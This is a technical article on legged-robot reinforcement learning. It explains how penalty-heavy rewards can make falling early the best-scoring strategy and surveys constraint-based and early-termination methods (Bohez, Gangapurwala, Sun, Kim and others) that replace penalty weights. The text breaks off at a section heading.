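# Replacing reward penalties with constraints or constraint-triggered terminations in legged robot learning

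## How penalties can teach a legged robot to end its episode early

Reinforcement learning has become a common way to produce walking controllers for legged robots. A controller tries actions in simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes to collect more reward. The reward has to express everything the designer wants. This includes the task, such as walking at a commanded speed, and requirements on how the robot moves, such as using moderate joint torque, moving smoothly and keeping its knees off the ground. Designers have mostly expressed these requirements as penalties, which are negative reward terms that grow in magnitude with quantities such as torque and acceleration.

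If the penalties outweigh the rewards at most steps, staying upright lowers the robot's total reward, so it scores better by falling at once and ending the episode. Since 2023, several research groups have taken most of the penalties out of the reward. Some turn them into constraints, which cap how much of an undesired quantity may accumulate. Others cut off the robot's future reward when it violates a limit. The questions are then whether these methods remove the incentive to fall and what a designer has to set in place of the penalty weights.

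### Policy, return and critic

A policy is the controller itself, usually a neural network that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for the four-legged robot ANYmal by simulating 4,096 copies of the robot at once on a single graphics card, which took under twenty minutes. Fifty times a second the policy chose target positions for the joints, and a low-level controller converted these into torques. After each such step $t$ the simulation returns a reward $r_t$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from a step onward:

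$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Rudin and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward two seconds (100 steps) ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Legged robot learning nearly always uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for legged robots, and *RSL-RL* (2025), which presents a training library for robotics, attributes its popularity to robustness and simplicity. PPO needs a second network, the critic, to estimate the continuation value, which is the discounted reward expected from the current step onward if the episode continues. PPO runs the current policy for a short time, makes the actions that led to more reward than the critic predicted more likely, and then discards the data. It limits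 each update so that the policy doesn't change too much at once.

An episode is one trial, and it can end in a termination or a time-out. After a termination, no further reward counts. In the ANYmal experiments, contact between the robot's body and the ground caused a termination. A time-out happens when the allotted time runs out, which was after 20 seconds in those experiments. Either event normally triggers a reset, which returns the simulated robot to a starting state. However, *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) stresses that an algorithm can stop counting future reward without resetting the robot, and its method depends on this distinction.

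The difference between termination and time-out shows up in the number that the critic learns to predict. In the notation of Sabatini and colleagues, slightly simplified, this target is

$$r_t + \gamma\, m_t\, V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $V(s_{t+1})$ is the critic's own estimate for the next state and $m_t$ is 0 after a failure and 1 otherwise, time-outs included. Practitioners call the use of the critic's estimate at this point bootstrapping. It is needed at a time-out because the robot could have gone on walking and, with no clock among its inputs, has no means of foreseeing the cut. Rudin and colleagues found that bootstrapping at time-outs raised total reward by roughly 10 to 20%.

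When a robot faces a long run of negative rewards, reaching the time limit doesn't remove them from its return, because the critic's negative estimate of future rewards is still included after a time-out. A fall replaces that estimate with zero, so falling can yield a higher return than continuing until the time limit.

### The weighted sum

The reward in the ANYmal experiments is a weighted sum of nine terms. Later rewards typically have the same form, and many projects reuse most of the terms.

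| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of commanded forward and sideways speed | $\exp(-\lVert v^*_{xy}-v_{xy}\rVert^2/0.25)$ | 1 |
| Tracking of commanded turning rate | $\exp(-(\omega^*_z-\omega_z)^2/0.25)$ | 0.5 |
| Vertical speed of the body | $-v_z^2$ | 4 |
| Roll and pitch rate of the body | $-\lVert\omega_{xy}\rVert^2$ | 0.05 |
| Joint accelerations and velocities | $-\lVert\ddot q\rVert^2-\lVert\dot q\rVert^2$ | 0.001 |
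| Joint torques | $-\lVert\tau\rVert^2$ | 0.00002 |
| Action rate (change of joint targets) | $-\lVert\dot q^*\rVert^2$ | 0.25 |
| Collisions of knees, shanks or feet | $-n$ | 0.001 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | $\sum_f (t_{\text{air},f}-0.5)$ | 2 |

Multiplying every weight by the length of the time step changes the scale of the total reward but not the proportions between its terms. The weights span a factor of 200,000, mostly because the units differ. Torque enters in squared newton-metres, and speed in squared metres per second. A body moving up or down at 0.5 m/s receives a penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, which equals the maximum reward for speed tracking. The air-time term, meant to encourage long steps, is also negative for any foot that has spent less than half a second off the ground.

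Most of these penalties have no threshold. The torque term penalizes every newton-metre, including those the robot needs in order to stand, so even a faultless walk is penalized at every step. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, the library of reward terms in NVIDIA's current simulation framework for robot learning, has similar squared penalties on torque, acceleration and action rate. It also has terms that stay at zero until a joint passes a position or velocity limit. These terms already resemble constraints, except that the designer still has to choose how heavily to penalize a violation.

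### When falling scores better than walking

Suppose the terms add up to the same reward $r$ at every step. Continuing forever is then worth

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

Stopping is worth 0, or $-P$ if the designer charges a termination penalty $P$ for a fall. So falling is the better choice whenever

$$-P > \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of $r = -0.05$ per step, continuing indefinitely has a return of −5. The robot does better by falling, which ends the episode, unless the penalty for falling exceeds 5. This advantage of stopping over continuing is the early-termination incentive. It depends on both the reward and the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the same reward per step gives continuing a return of −50, so the penalty must exceed 50 to deter falling.

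A fall takes time, but this doesn't rescue the argument. If the robot hits the ground after $k$ steps, it has paid $r$ for each of them in either case, and the gain from falling is

$$\gamma^k\left(-P-\frac{r}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The gain from falling has the same sign for every $k$ and is largest when $k$ is small, so the quickest fall is the best one. With no termination penalty, a robot that falls within half a second (25 steps) collects about −1.1 instead of −5. If the fall involves more violent motion than standing, the penalty will be somewhat larger, but it would have to grow by nearly four before staying up became better.

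In these formulas, $r$ is the reward the current policy receives, which is very low early in training. Suppose a robot is commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s but thrashes on the spot. Its speed error is 1 m/s, so its speed-tracking reward is exp(−4), about 0.02 out of a possible 1. If it also turns at 0.5 rad/s when it should go straight, its turning reward is about 0.18. A vertical speed of 0.3 m/s subtracts 0.36, and torques of 20 Nm at each of twelve joints subtract roughly another 0.1. The sum is already near −0.25, before any penalties for joint accelerations, action changes or collisions.

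The tracking term makes the problem worse because its slope at an error of 1 m/s is a tenth of its slope at 0.5 m/s, so a small improvement in speed at the larger error adds almost nothing to the reward. Reducing the penalties raises the reward immediately, and falling stops all of them at once. A competent walker might collect a positive reward at every step and so benefit from staying up, but PPO compares actions with the return expected under the current policy. Once the policy has learned to drop, its training data consist of short falls, which provide little information about how to walk.

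An Isaac Lab user described what looks like this pattern in *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum. The user had adapted a stock configuration to their own four-legged robot. During training, the reward rose from very low to around zero, while the mean episode length fell from high to almost zero. The robot appeared, moved its legs wildly and hit the ground. A bad starting height or a wrong joint setting could produce the same curves, so the cause is uncertain.

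### Repairs inside the reward

Designers have several ways to make survival pay without giving up the weighted sum. Each of them changes something else as well.

The bluntest fix is to clip each step's total reward at zero, so that the step earns $\max(0, \sum_i w_i r_i)$, where $r_i$ are the reward terms and $w_i$ their weights. Rudin and colleagues don't mention clipping in their paper, but the code they released with it has an option for it. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework that builds on that code, lists this on its settings page, *legged robot config*, as `only_positive_rewards`. The option is on by default, and the termination penalty is zero. After clipping, continuing can never be worth less than stopping, and it is worth more if there is any chance of a positive reward on a later step.

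The drawback of clipping is that a step with a total of −0.01 and a step with a total of −3 both earn zero. An untrained robot spends most of its time in this negative range, where reducing violations doesn't raise its reward unless the total becomes positive. Clipping can also reverse the ranking of two behaviours. For example, suppose one gait earns 0.01 on each of two steps, and another earns 0.03 on the first step and −0.20 on the second, when a leg slams into the ground. The raw sums are 0.02 and −0.17, but after clipping they are 0.02 and 0.03, so the slamming gait ranks higher. Isaac Lab uses clipping on a smaller scale. Its penalty on excess joint velocity stops growing at 1 rad/s per joint, "to avoid huge penalties", according to a comment in the source code.

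An alive bonus adds a constant $b$ to every step on which the robot hasn't failed. In the example above, 0.05 a step would exactly cancel the loss. A termination penalty looks like a different tool, since it charges once, at the fall, but the two are closely related. For a robot that falls after $T$ steps, the bonus adds up to

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

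The first part is the same for every policy. The second is the amount that a termination penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ would subtract from the return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a per-step bonus of 0.05 and a termination penalty of 5 therefore rank policies the same way, provided that time-outs bootstrap correctly. They differ in how easily a policy learns from them, because the bonus arrives at every step, while the penalty arrives at the end and the critic has to learn to predict it.

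Both bias the robot towards caution. Suppose standing still earns only the bonus, while walking earns 0.05 more per step but carries a 1% risk of a fall at every step, as it might early in training. With a bonus of 0.02, standing is worth 2 and walking about 3.5. With a bonus of 0.15, standing is worth 15 and walking only about 10, so the robot does best to stand still and ignore the command. The designer has to set the bonus high enough to keep the robot from falling, but not so high that it may stop walking, and this range shifts whenever a penalty weight changes.

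A different form keeps the reward positive by construction. It multiplies the task reward by an exponential of the penalties,

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\, e^{-k},$$

where $k \ge 0$ is the weighted sum of the penalties. As long as the task reward is never negative, the product isn't either, and larger penalties always lower it, so the flat region that clipping creates doesn't appear. But each factor now mutes the other. When tracking is at 2% of its maximum, the penalties act at 2% of their full strength too. When $k = 3$, improvements in tracking count for only 5% of their normal value. An untrained robot usually suffers from both at once. And the weights inside $k$ still need tuning.

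In Isaac Lab today, the designer has to choose among these repairs for each task. Isaac Lab provides `is_alive`, which returns 1 for every robot that hasn't failed, and `is_terminated`, which returns 1 on a failure and 0 on a time-out. The documentation for mjlab, another robot-learning framework, describes functions with the same names and recommends a positive weight for the first, as a survival bonus, and a negative weight for the second. Each task's configuration sets the weights, which vary a good deal between tasks.

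Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, a third-party copy of Isaac Lab's settings for the humanoid H1, lists a termination penalty with a weight of −200 and two tracking terms with weights of 1. One fall cancels the reward from a hundred steps of perfect tracking. At a discount factor of 0.99, that equals the total discounted reward for tracking perfectly forever, and falling would increase the return only if the other terms averaged below −2 a step. For Unitree's humanoid G1, the *Parameter Tuning Guide*, a set of third-party notes, lists an alive bonus of 0.15 and tracking weights of 1.0 and 0.5. By the equivalence above, that bonus is equivalent to a termination penalty of 15 in the same units, less than a tenth of the H1 figure. The two robots have different penalty terms, so neither value is clearly wrong, but the difference suggests that the choice depends little on any general rule.

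### Taking the penalties out

All these fixes keep the penalty weights, which are a nuisance even when the policy hasn't learned to end episodes early. Rudin and colleagues reported gaits with a dragging leg or an unusually high or low body, and had to tune the weights before the policy met all their requirements. On the real ANYmal, they sent the policy's output directly to the motors without further checks, so any restraint in the robot's motion had to come from training. When they moved to the Unitree A1, a quadruped that weighs about a quarter as much, they had to reduce the torque penalties.

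Chane-Sane and colleagues argue that a torque limit has a clear physical meaning and shouldn't depend on a search over weights. A weight of 0.00002 on squared torque sets how the policy trades effort against speed, but it doesn't tell us whether a given motor will stay below 3 Nm. A policy that balances the two well on average may still exceed the limit at an obstacle if the reward it gains outweighs the penalty.

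The standard alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It keeps the reward for the task and gives every unwanted quantity a signal of its own, a cost $c_i$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big] \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\epsilon_i$ is the budget, the amount of accumulated cost that the designer permits. The limit, by contrast, applies at a single step. If the limit is 3 Nm and the cost is 1 whenever a joint exceeds it, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ a budget of 1 lets the robot exceed the limit on about 1% of steps, since the discount weights add up to 100. In practice, Chane-Sane and colleagues drop the budget and give each violation a probability of cutting off all later reward. They assume that the reward is never negative.

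If only tracking terms remain in the reward, $r$ can't fall below zero. Continuing the episode is then worth at least as much as ending it, so the inequality that favoured falling can't hold. This requires every remaining term to be non-negative, but the air-time term in the table above can be negative.

Constraint costs also stop accumulating when an episode terminates, so a robot can stay within its budget by falling early. Suppose a robot early in training violates a limit so often that its cost averages 0.3 per step. Over a 100-step episode, it accumulates a cost of 30 against a budget of 1. If it falls after three steps, it accumulates only 0.9 and satisfies the constraint. The reward no longer encourages falling, but the budget might. Whether it does depends on how the algorithm enforces the constraint and on the values the designer now sets instead of penalty weights, which are a limit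 for each quantity and either a budget or a probability of termination.

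## First constrained formulations: cost budgets and ending the episode at a violation (2019–2022)

Before 2023, researchers had tried two ways of taking penalties out of the reward. One was to keep a separate running total of an unwanted quantity, such as motor power, alongside the task reward and constrain the trade-off between the two. The other was to end the episode as soon as the agent broke a rule. Later methods for legged robots build on both ideas.

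### A minimum for the task reward

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) aimed to suppress bang-bang control, in which a policy switches rapidly between its most extreme commands. Such policies can score well in simulation, but they waste energy and wear out parts on a real machine.

The CMDP described above maximizes reward and caps cost. Bohez and colleagues swapped the two, minimizing cost while keeping the reward above a minimum:

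$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big] \ge \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $Q_c$ and $Q_r$ are the expected discounted sums of cost and reward after the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar r$ is the lowest acceptable reward per step. If the reward is forward speed in metres per second, a minimum of 0.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$ requires a $Q_r$ of at least 50. The designer therefore chooses a minimum speed instead of a penalty weight.

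A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the minimum. This is a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training until the constraint holds. The policy maximizes

$$\frac{\lambda\left(Q_r - \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\right) - Q_c}{\lambda+1},$$

while a second update raises $\lambda$ when $Q_r$ is below the minimum and lowers it when $Q_r$ is above. Dividing by $\lambda+1$ stops the whole expression from growing very large while the robot still can't do its task. It also gives the cost a weight of $1/(\lambda+1)$. Bohez and colleagues started $\lambda$ at its maximum, so the cost counted for almost nothing at first.

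This starting point weakens the incentive to fall, because the cost gains weight only once the robot can do the task. A robot that falls early also can't reach a $Q_r$ of 50, however little energy it uses. The paper's experiments measured effort and speed, so they didn't test this effect directly.

A minimum average speed still lets a robot alternate between moving too slowly and too fast. Bohez and colleagues therefore trained a network to output a different multiplier $\lambda$ for each state. They compared this with using a single multiplier on a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg, walking over rough ground. With state-dependent multipliers, the robot stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less power than with a single multiplier, which produced large swings in speed during training.

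The Minitaur's reward was its forward speed and nothing else. Its cost was motor power, plus a fixed charge whenever a leg hit the body. For comparison, Bohez and colleagues trained policies with fixed weights on the same cost and capped their reward at the target speed. At a target of 0.5 m/s, the averages over four training runs were:

| Method | Speed relative to target (m/s) | Cost (W) |
|---|---|---|
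| Fixed weight 0.003 | −0.50 | 61 |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | +0.13 | 251 |
| Fixed weight 0.0003 | +0.13 | 333 |
| Fixed weight 0.0001 | +0.26 | 808 |
| Constrained | +0.05 | 143 |

Tripling the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.003 made a robot that had walked slightly too fast stand still. The penalty for moving outweighed the reward, a cause similar to that of deliberate falling. At 0.1 m/s, a policy trained with a fixed weight of 0.001 was as accurate as the constrained policy and used less power, 104 W against 127 W. At the four higher target speeds, the constrained policy used roughly a third to a half less power than the policy trained with that weight.

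On a simulated humanoid that had to stand up, the constrained method cut control effort by 80% compared with the benchmark's standard reward, with almost the same task performance. When the humanoid had to walk, the task reward fell from 0.96 to 0.87 out of 1, because walking more slowly saves effort and the objective gives no benefit for exceeding the required minimum. Designers who use this method should therefore expect performance close to that minimum. The study tested walking only in simulation, and its only real robot was an arm.

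### Three grades of limit on ANYmal

In *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis (2020) applied constraints to a real four-legged robot, the 33 kg ANYmal. Their policy had to follow commanded speeds, and they sorted its constraints into three grades.

| Grade | Examples | Consequence of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Excess joint speed or acceleration, poor foot clearance | A penalty in the reward |
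| Hard | Joint speed above 15 rad/s, joint acceleration above 300 rad/s², a foot outside its permitted region | A separate cost |
| No-go | Joint speed, joint acceleration or loss of balance past a further threshold | Termination and a negative terminal reward |

The reward kept most of its usual penalties, including those on torque, foot slip, abrupt joint movement and body tilt. Only the hard limits became CMDP constraints, with costs that grow with the size of the violation. For joint speed $\dot q$, the cost is $\lVert\max(|\dot q|-\dot q_{\text{limit}},0)\rVert^2$, which is zero below the limit.

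Gangapurwala and colleagues first tried to enforce the budgets strictly from the start, using Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). This method estimates how an update would change each accumulated cost and then looks for an update that stays within budget. After five billion simulation steps, they had seen no improvement. They then split training into two phases. In the first, the policy maximized

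$$L^{\text{PPO}} - \sum_i \zeta_i\, J_{C_i},$$

where $L^{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's usual objective, $J_{C_i}$ is the accumulated cost for constraint $i$, and $\zeta_i$ is a fixed weight. In the second phase, they imposed the budgets as strict constraints.

The paper describes $\zeta_i$ as an "experimentally tuned hyperparameter", so the first phase, which took 450 million of the 470 million simulation steps, still uses a weighted sum, with some penalties moved from the reward into a separate term. The robot can still avoid these penalties by falling early, so the designer again has to choose a negative terminal reward large enough to deter this.

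Their handling of no-go violations resembles later methods that end an episode at the first violation. When a robot crossed a no-go limit, the algorithm deleted the recorded steps since the robot had crossed the corresponding hard limit and attached the negative terminal reward to the last remaining step. If the robot returned within the hard limit before reaching the no-go limit, it received a bonus. This encourages recovery, but if the bonus exceeds the weighted cost of a brief violation, a robot can gain reward by crossing the hard limit and coming back.

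Training alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation of a hand-designed trotting controller, hence "guided" in the title. Without imitation, the constrained method needed about 1.6 billion steps instead of 470 million. Ordinary PPO needed about 2 billion steps and at least 20 rounds of reward tuning to produce a similar trot.

In simulation, the guided policy exceeded the joint-speed limit 0.0012% of the time and the acceleration limit 0.0018% of the time, while an unconstrained policy exceeded them 1.17% and 1.25% of the time. On the real robot, the guided policy's rates rose to 0.020% and 0.049%. The reductions in simulation are large, but they can't be attributed to the constraints alone, because the guided policy had also imitated a controller with a steady trot. Gangapurwala and colleagues also note that retuning the reward could change the unconstrained policy's behaviour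 considerably.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

A simpler approach is to end the episode when the agent uses up its budget, so that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle the constraint. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formalized this approach. A later workshop version was titled *Constrained MDPs can be Solved by Early-Termination with Recurrent Models*.

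The early-terminated Markov decision process (ET-MDP) formulation starts from a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a fixed episode length of $H$ steps, no discounting, and deterministic transitions. A running total, $b_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} c_k$, records the cost so far. While $b_t$ is within the budget $\epsilon$, the agent receives its normal reward. Once $b_t$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the agent receives a single terminal reward $r_e$ and the episode ends. The resulting ET-MDP has no separate constraint.

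Sun and colleagues prove that the ET-MDP and the original CMDP have the same optimal policy if $r_e$ is small enough, which in practice means sufficiently negative. A policy that stays within budget never triggers a termination, so it earns the same return in both problems. A policy that breaks the budget at step $h$ earns its rewards up to that point plus $r_e$. Staying within budget is therefore optimal if

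$$r_e < V^* - \sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t$$

for every policy that breaks it, where $V^*$ is the best return available within the budget. The argument assumes that at least one policy can stay within budget.

Without this condition, violating a constraint can increase the return for the same reason that falling can. If the best permitted walk gets a reward of −0.05 per step over 1,000 steps, $r_e$ has to be below −49.95 to make a violation on the first step worse than walking. The robot can also end the episode without falling, for example by pushing hard against the ground once if the constraint is a torque limit.

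A designer can also meet the condition by leaving $r_e$ at zero and adding a constant to the reward at every step, like an alive bonus. In the example, an offset of 0.06 raises the walk's return to +10, while an immediate violation yields only 0.01. In general, an offset $b$ adds $Hb$ to the return of a permitted policy but only $hb$ to that of a policy that ends its episode at step $h$, so the violation reduces the return by an extra $(H-h)b$.

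That extra loss shrinks as the episode nears its end and is zero on the last step, whereas a negative $r_e$ deters a violation equally at any time. Discounted training that bootstraps at time-outs avoids this problem. Even then, an offset that makes every reward positive may not be enough to deter violations. The robot loses future reward by stopping, but a violation can still increase the return if the final step carries a large enough reward.

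The proof applies to optimal policies, and a policy in training may be far from optimal. For example, in one of the paper's tasks, an agent has 32 steps to cross a maze without touching lava. It loses 0.1 per step until it reaches the goal, where it earns 30 per step. With $r_e = 0$, the optimal policy would still avoid the lava, because reaching the goal and staying there is worth far more. But an agent that has never found the goal loses 3.2 by wandering safely and only 0.1 by stepping straight into the lava. Sun and colleagues set $r_e$ to −10 in the mazes, which makes wandering the better option.

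They set $r_e$ to −1 in their other tasks. In principle, any lower value should also work, but a very negative $r_e$ made their agents overcautious. On three navigation tasks, lowering it reduced both the cost and the task reward. Choosing $r_e$ therefore involves some of the same trial and error as choosing a penalty weight.

### Results on mazes and simulated walkers

Ending episodes early saves training time but also limits what the agent sees. For deterministic problems with a finite number of states, Sun and colleagues compare worst-case bounds on how much reward an algorithm loses while it learns. If $|S_c|$ of the $|S|$ states are forbidden and the agent can't leave them, the bounds differ by a factor of at least

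$$\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1}.$$

Early termination roughly halves the worst-case loss when half of 1,000 states are forbidden. But an agent whose episodes keep ending near the start learns little about the rest of the environment. To compensate, Sun and colleagues gave their policy a recurrent network that summarizes the last few steps, hoping it would generalize better to unfamiliar states. They combined it with TD3, an algorithm that stores and reuses old data instead of discarding it as PPO does.

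In the mazes, the combined method succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs on the easy level and 8 out of 10 on the hard one. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier succeeded in 3 and 1, CPO in 4 and 0, and plain TD3 in 2 and 2. The comparison changes the learning algorithm, the network and the treatment of constraints at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to early termination alone.

The navigation tasks had nonzero budgets. For example, an agent collecting apples could hit an average of one bomb every ten games. Such an agent needs to track how much of its budget is left. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* later studied a related setting in which the agent may never exceed its budget. It proved that a policy based only on the current state may not be enough there, but one that also uses the accumulated cost can be optimal. Sun and colleagues mostly avoided this complication by setting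 the budget to zero and ending the episode at the first cost. On a car-navigation task, this stricter rule led to less cost and more reward than giving the policy its remaining budget and time.

The stricter rule can also make a task impossible. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in an area surrounded by a forbidden ring and has to cross the ring once to reach its goal. The agent can do this with a budget of one crossing, but with a budget of zero it never learns what lies outside.

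In the tasks closest to legged robotics, three standard simulated bodies (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid) had to move forward without falling. Sun and colleagues removed the usual alive bonus during training. TD3 learned to move forward on all three bodies with early termination but failed without it, whether or not it used the recurrent network. Ending the episode at a fall is a much milder rule than ending it whenever a joint exceeds a torque limit, because a good policy has no reason to fall.

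### Why a yes-or-no signal gives no direction for recovery

A torque limit is harder to handle this way because an untrained robot exceeds it constantly. Suppose each of twelve joints has an independent 10% chance of exceeding its limit at any step. The chance of at least one violation per step is then $1-0.9^{12}$, or about 72%, so the average episode lasts 1.4 steps, which is too short for the robot to discover the reward for walking.

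The signal also doesn't depend on the size of a violation. With a limit of 3 Nm, torques of 3.1 Nm and 30 Nm both give the same $r_e$ and end the episode immediately. If the policy's torques are so high that every action it tries breaks the limit, a slightly gentler action receives no more reward, so the data gives no indication of which way to change the policy. The data also contains no examples of a robot returning within the limit, because each episode stops at the violation.

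Gangapurwala and colleagues' costs increase with the size of the violation. With their joint-speed limit of 15 rad/s, a joint moving at 16 rad/s has a cost of 1, and one moving at 30 rad/s has a cost of 225, so slowing down lowers the cost even while the joint is still over its limit. Early termination avoids their cost weights but treats small and large violations alike. When Chane-Sane and colleagues later tried the ET-MDP on a real set of joint limits for the Solo-12 quadruped, it failed.

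## Constraints on accumulated cost replace most penalty terms (2023)

Two research groups replaced most of the usual penalties with limits on accumulated cost. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used eleven constraints and only three reward terms to train walking controllers for seven robots. Soon afterwards, in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) compared five algorithms for keeping accumulated costs within such limits. In both studies, exceeding a torque limit does not end the episode, so the training data can include the robot's return to an allowed torque.

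### Capping how often and capping how much

Kim and colleagues use two kinds of constraint. A probabilistic constraint limits how often an undesirable event may occur. Its cost is 1 on every step when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of steps on which the event occurs. The designer sets a budget $D$ for this share. A robot has to vary its actions at random to learn, and random actions occasionally break almost any limit, so Kim and colleagues set most of these budgets to 0.025, or one step in forty, rather than zero.

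An average constraint caps the mean of a physical quantity. For example, a foot on slippery ground slides a little even when the robot walks well, so capping the average sliding speed makes more sense than counting every slip. The cost is then the sliding speed, and the limit is in metres per second.

The algorithm works with discounted sums instead of averages, so it converts each budget:

$$d = \frac{D}{1-\gamma}.$$

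This is the discounted sum of a cost of $D$ at every step, forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 0.025 becomes 2.5, and an average sliding speed of 0.2 m/s becomes 20.

### A penalty weight that depends on the unused budget

Liu, Ding and Liu, in *IPO*, had proposed enforcing budgets with a logarithmic barrier, a term that falls towards minus infinity as a cost approaches its budget. The policy maximizes

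$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_{C_k}$ is the accumulated cost for constraint $k$, and $\beta$ sets the steepness of the barrier. Near a given policy, each extra unit of accumulated cost lowers this objective by

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,(d_k - J_{C_k})}.$$

The barrier therefore acts like a penalty weight that grows as the budget runs out. With $\beta = 100$ and a budget of 2.5, the weight rises from 0.01 at an accumulated cost of 1.5 to 0.1 at 2.4 and 1 at 2.49. A constraint that the robot satisfies by a wide margin has almost no effect, so the designer can keep it even for robots that don't need it.

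The logarithm is undefined once a cost exceeds its budget, and an untrained robot exceeds several budgets at once. One workaround is to pick a violated constraint and reduce its cost until it meets its budget, then move on to the next, but this becomes slow with many constraints. Kim and colleagues instead loosen the budget temporarily. At policy update $i$, they set it to

$$d_k^{\,i} = \max\big(d_k,\; J_{C_k}(\pi_i) + \alpha d_k\big),$$

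with $\alpha = 0.02$. Suppose a robot violates a limit on 30% of steps, which gives an accumulated cost of 30 against a budget of 2.5. The temporary budget is 30.05, just above the current cost, so the barrier is defined and pushes the cost down. The next update starts from the lower cost and sets a tighter budget, until the original one applies. Foot clearance needs a small adjustment to this formula, because its budget is negative and the margin $\alpha d_k$ would be too.

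The unused budget at the start of an update is now at least $\alpha d_k$, so the starting weight is at most $1/(\beta\alpha d_k)$, or 0.2 in this example. While the robot is over budget, each update starts at that weight, however large the excess. In effect, the algorithm starts with a fixed penalty weight and lowers it once the robot is comfortably within budget. The designer doesn't choose this weight for each term, since it follows from the budget and two settings that Kim and colleagues kept the same for all their robots. They also rescale the costs so that a cost's units don't affect its influence, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.

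Their sensitivity tests are consistent with this interpretation. Multiplying either $\beta$ or $\alpha$ by ten lowers the maximum starting weight by the same factor, and the two changes had nearly the same effect. Unwanted body motion rose to 0.45 and 0.44, above the budget of 0.35. Dividing $\beta$ by ten made the robot satisfy its constraints by a wide margin but follow speed commands less well. Dividing $\alpha$ by ten mainly made the early updates smaller.

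*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* later varied budgets differently, adjusting both cost budgets and a reward budget during training. Its tests included a quadruped with several constraints.

Kim and colleagues updated the policy with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. TRPO tries progressively smaller steps until one satisfies its conditions, which here include the budgets. PPO also worked and was easier to implement, but training with it was less stable.

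Each constraint also needs a critic to predict its future cost. Kim and colleagues used a single network with one output per constraint. For ten constraints, this network had 0.1 million parameters and took 0.23 seconds per update, while ten separate networks of the same size had 1 million parameters in total and took 0.56 seconds. The separate networks predicted costs slightly more accurately, but the robots collected similar rewards with both designs.

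### Eleven constraints and three reward terms

The constraints cover both the robot's physical limits and its style of walking. For Raibo, the quadruped on which Kim and colleagues developed the method, they were:

| Constraint | Type | Cost at each step | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Probabilistic | Share of joints outside their permitted range | 0.025 |
| Joint speed | Probabilistic | Share of joints above the motor's limit | 0.025 |
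| Joint torque | Probabilistic | Share of joints above the motor's limit | 0.025 |
| Body contact | Probabilistic | 1 if any part other than a foot makes contact | 0.025 |
| Body height and tilt | Probabilistic | 1 if either is outside its permitted range | 0.025 |
| Gait | Probabilistic | Share of feet out of step with a set rhythm | 0.25 |
| Unwanted body motion | Average | Mean of vertical speed, roll rate and pitch rate | 0.35 |
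| Foot slip | Average | Mean sliding speed of feet in contact | 0.2 m/s |
| Foot clearance | Average | Mean peak height of the feet, with the sign reversed | −0.07 m |
| Foot height | Average | Height of the highest foot | 0.11 m |
| Asymmetry | Average | Difference between actions in mirrored situations | 0.1 |

The joint limits can come from the simulator's robot description file. The budgets for these constraints are looser than they look, because the cost is the fraction of all joints that exceed their limits. With twelve joints, a budget of 0.025 lets one joint exceed its limit on 30% of steps if the other eleven never do.

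The remaining reward is

$$
\begin{aligned}
r = {}& -k_c\big(\lVert v^*_{xy}-v_{xy}\rVert^2 + (\omega^*_z-\omega_z)^2\big) - k_\tau\lVert\tau\rVert^2 \\
& - k_s\big(\lVert q^*_t-q^*_{t-1}\rVert^2 + \lVert q^*_t-2q^*_{t-1}+q^*_{t-2}\rVert^2\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line penalizes joint torque and errors in following the commanded speed and turning rate. The second penalizes abrupt changes in the joint targets $q^*$. The method therefore keeps two of the usual penalties, on torque and on abrupt changes, and also expresses the task of following commands as a penalty.

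### One coefficient for seven robots

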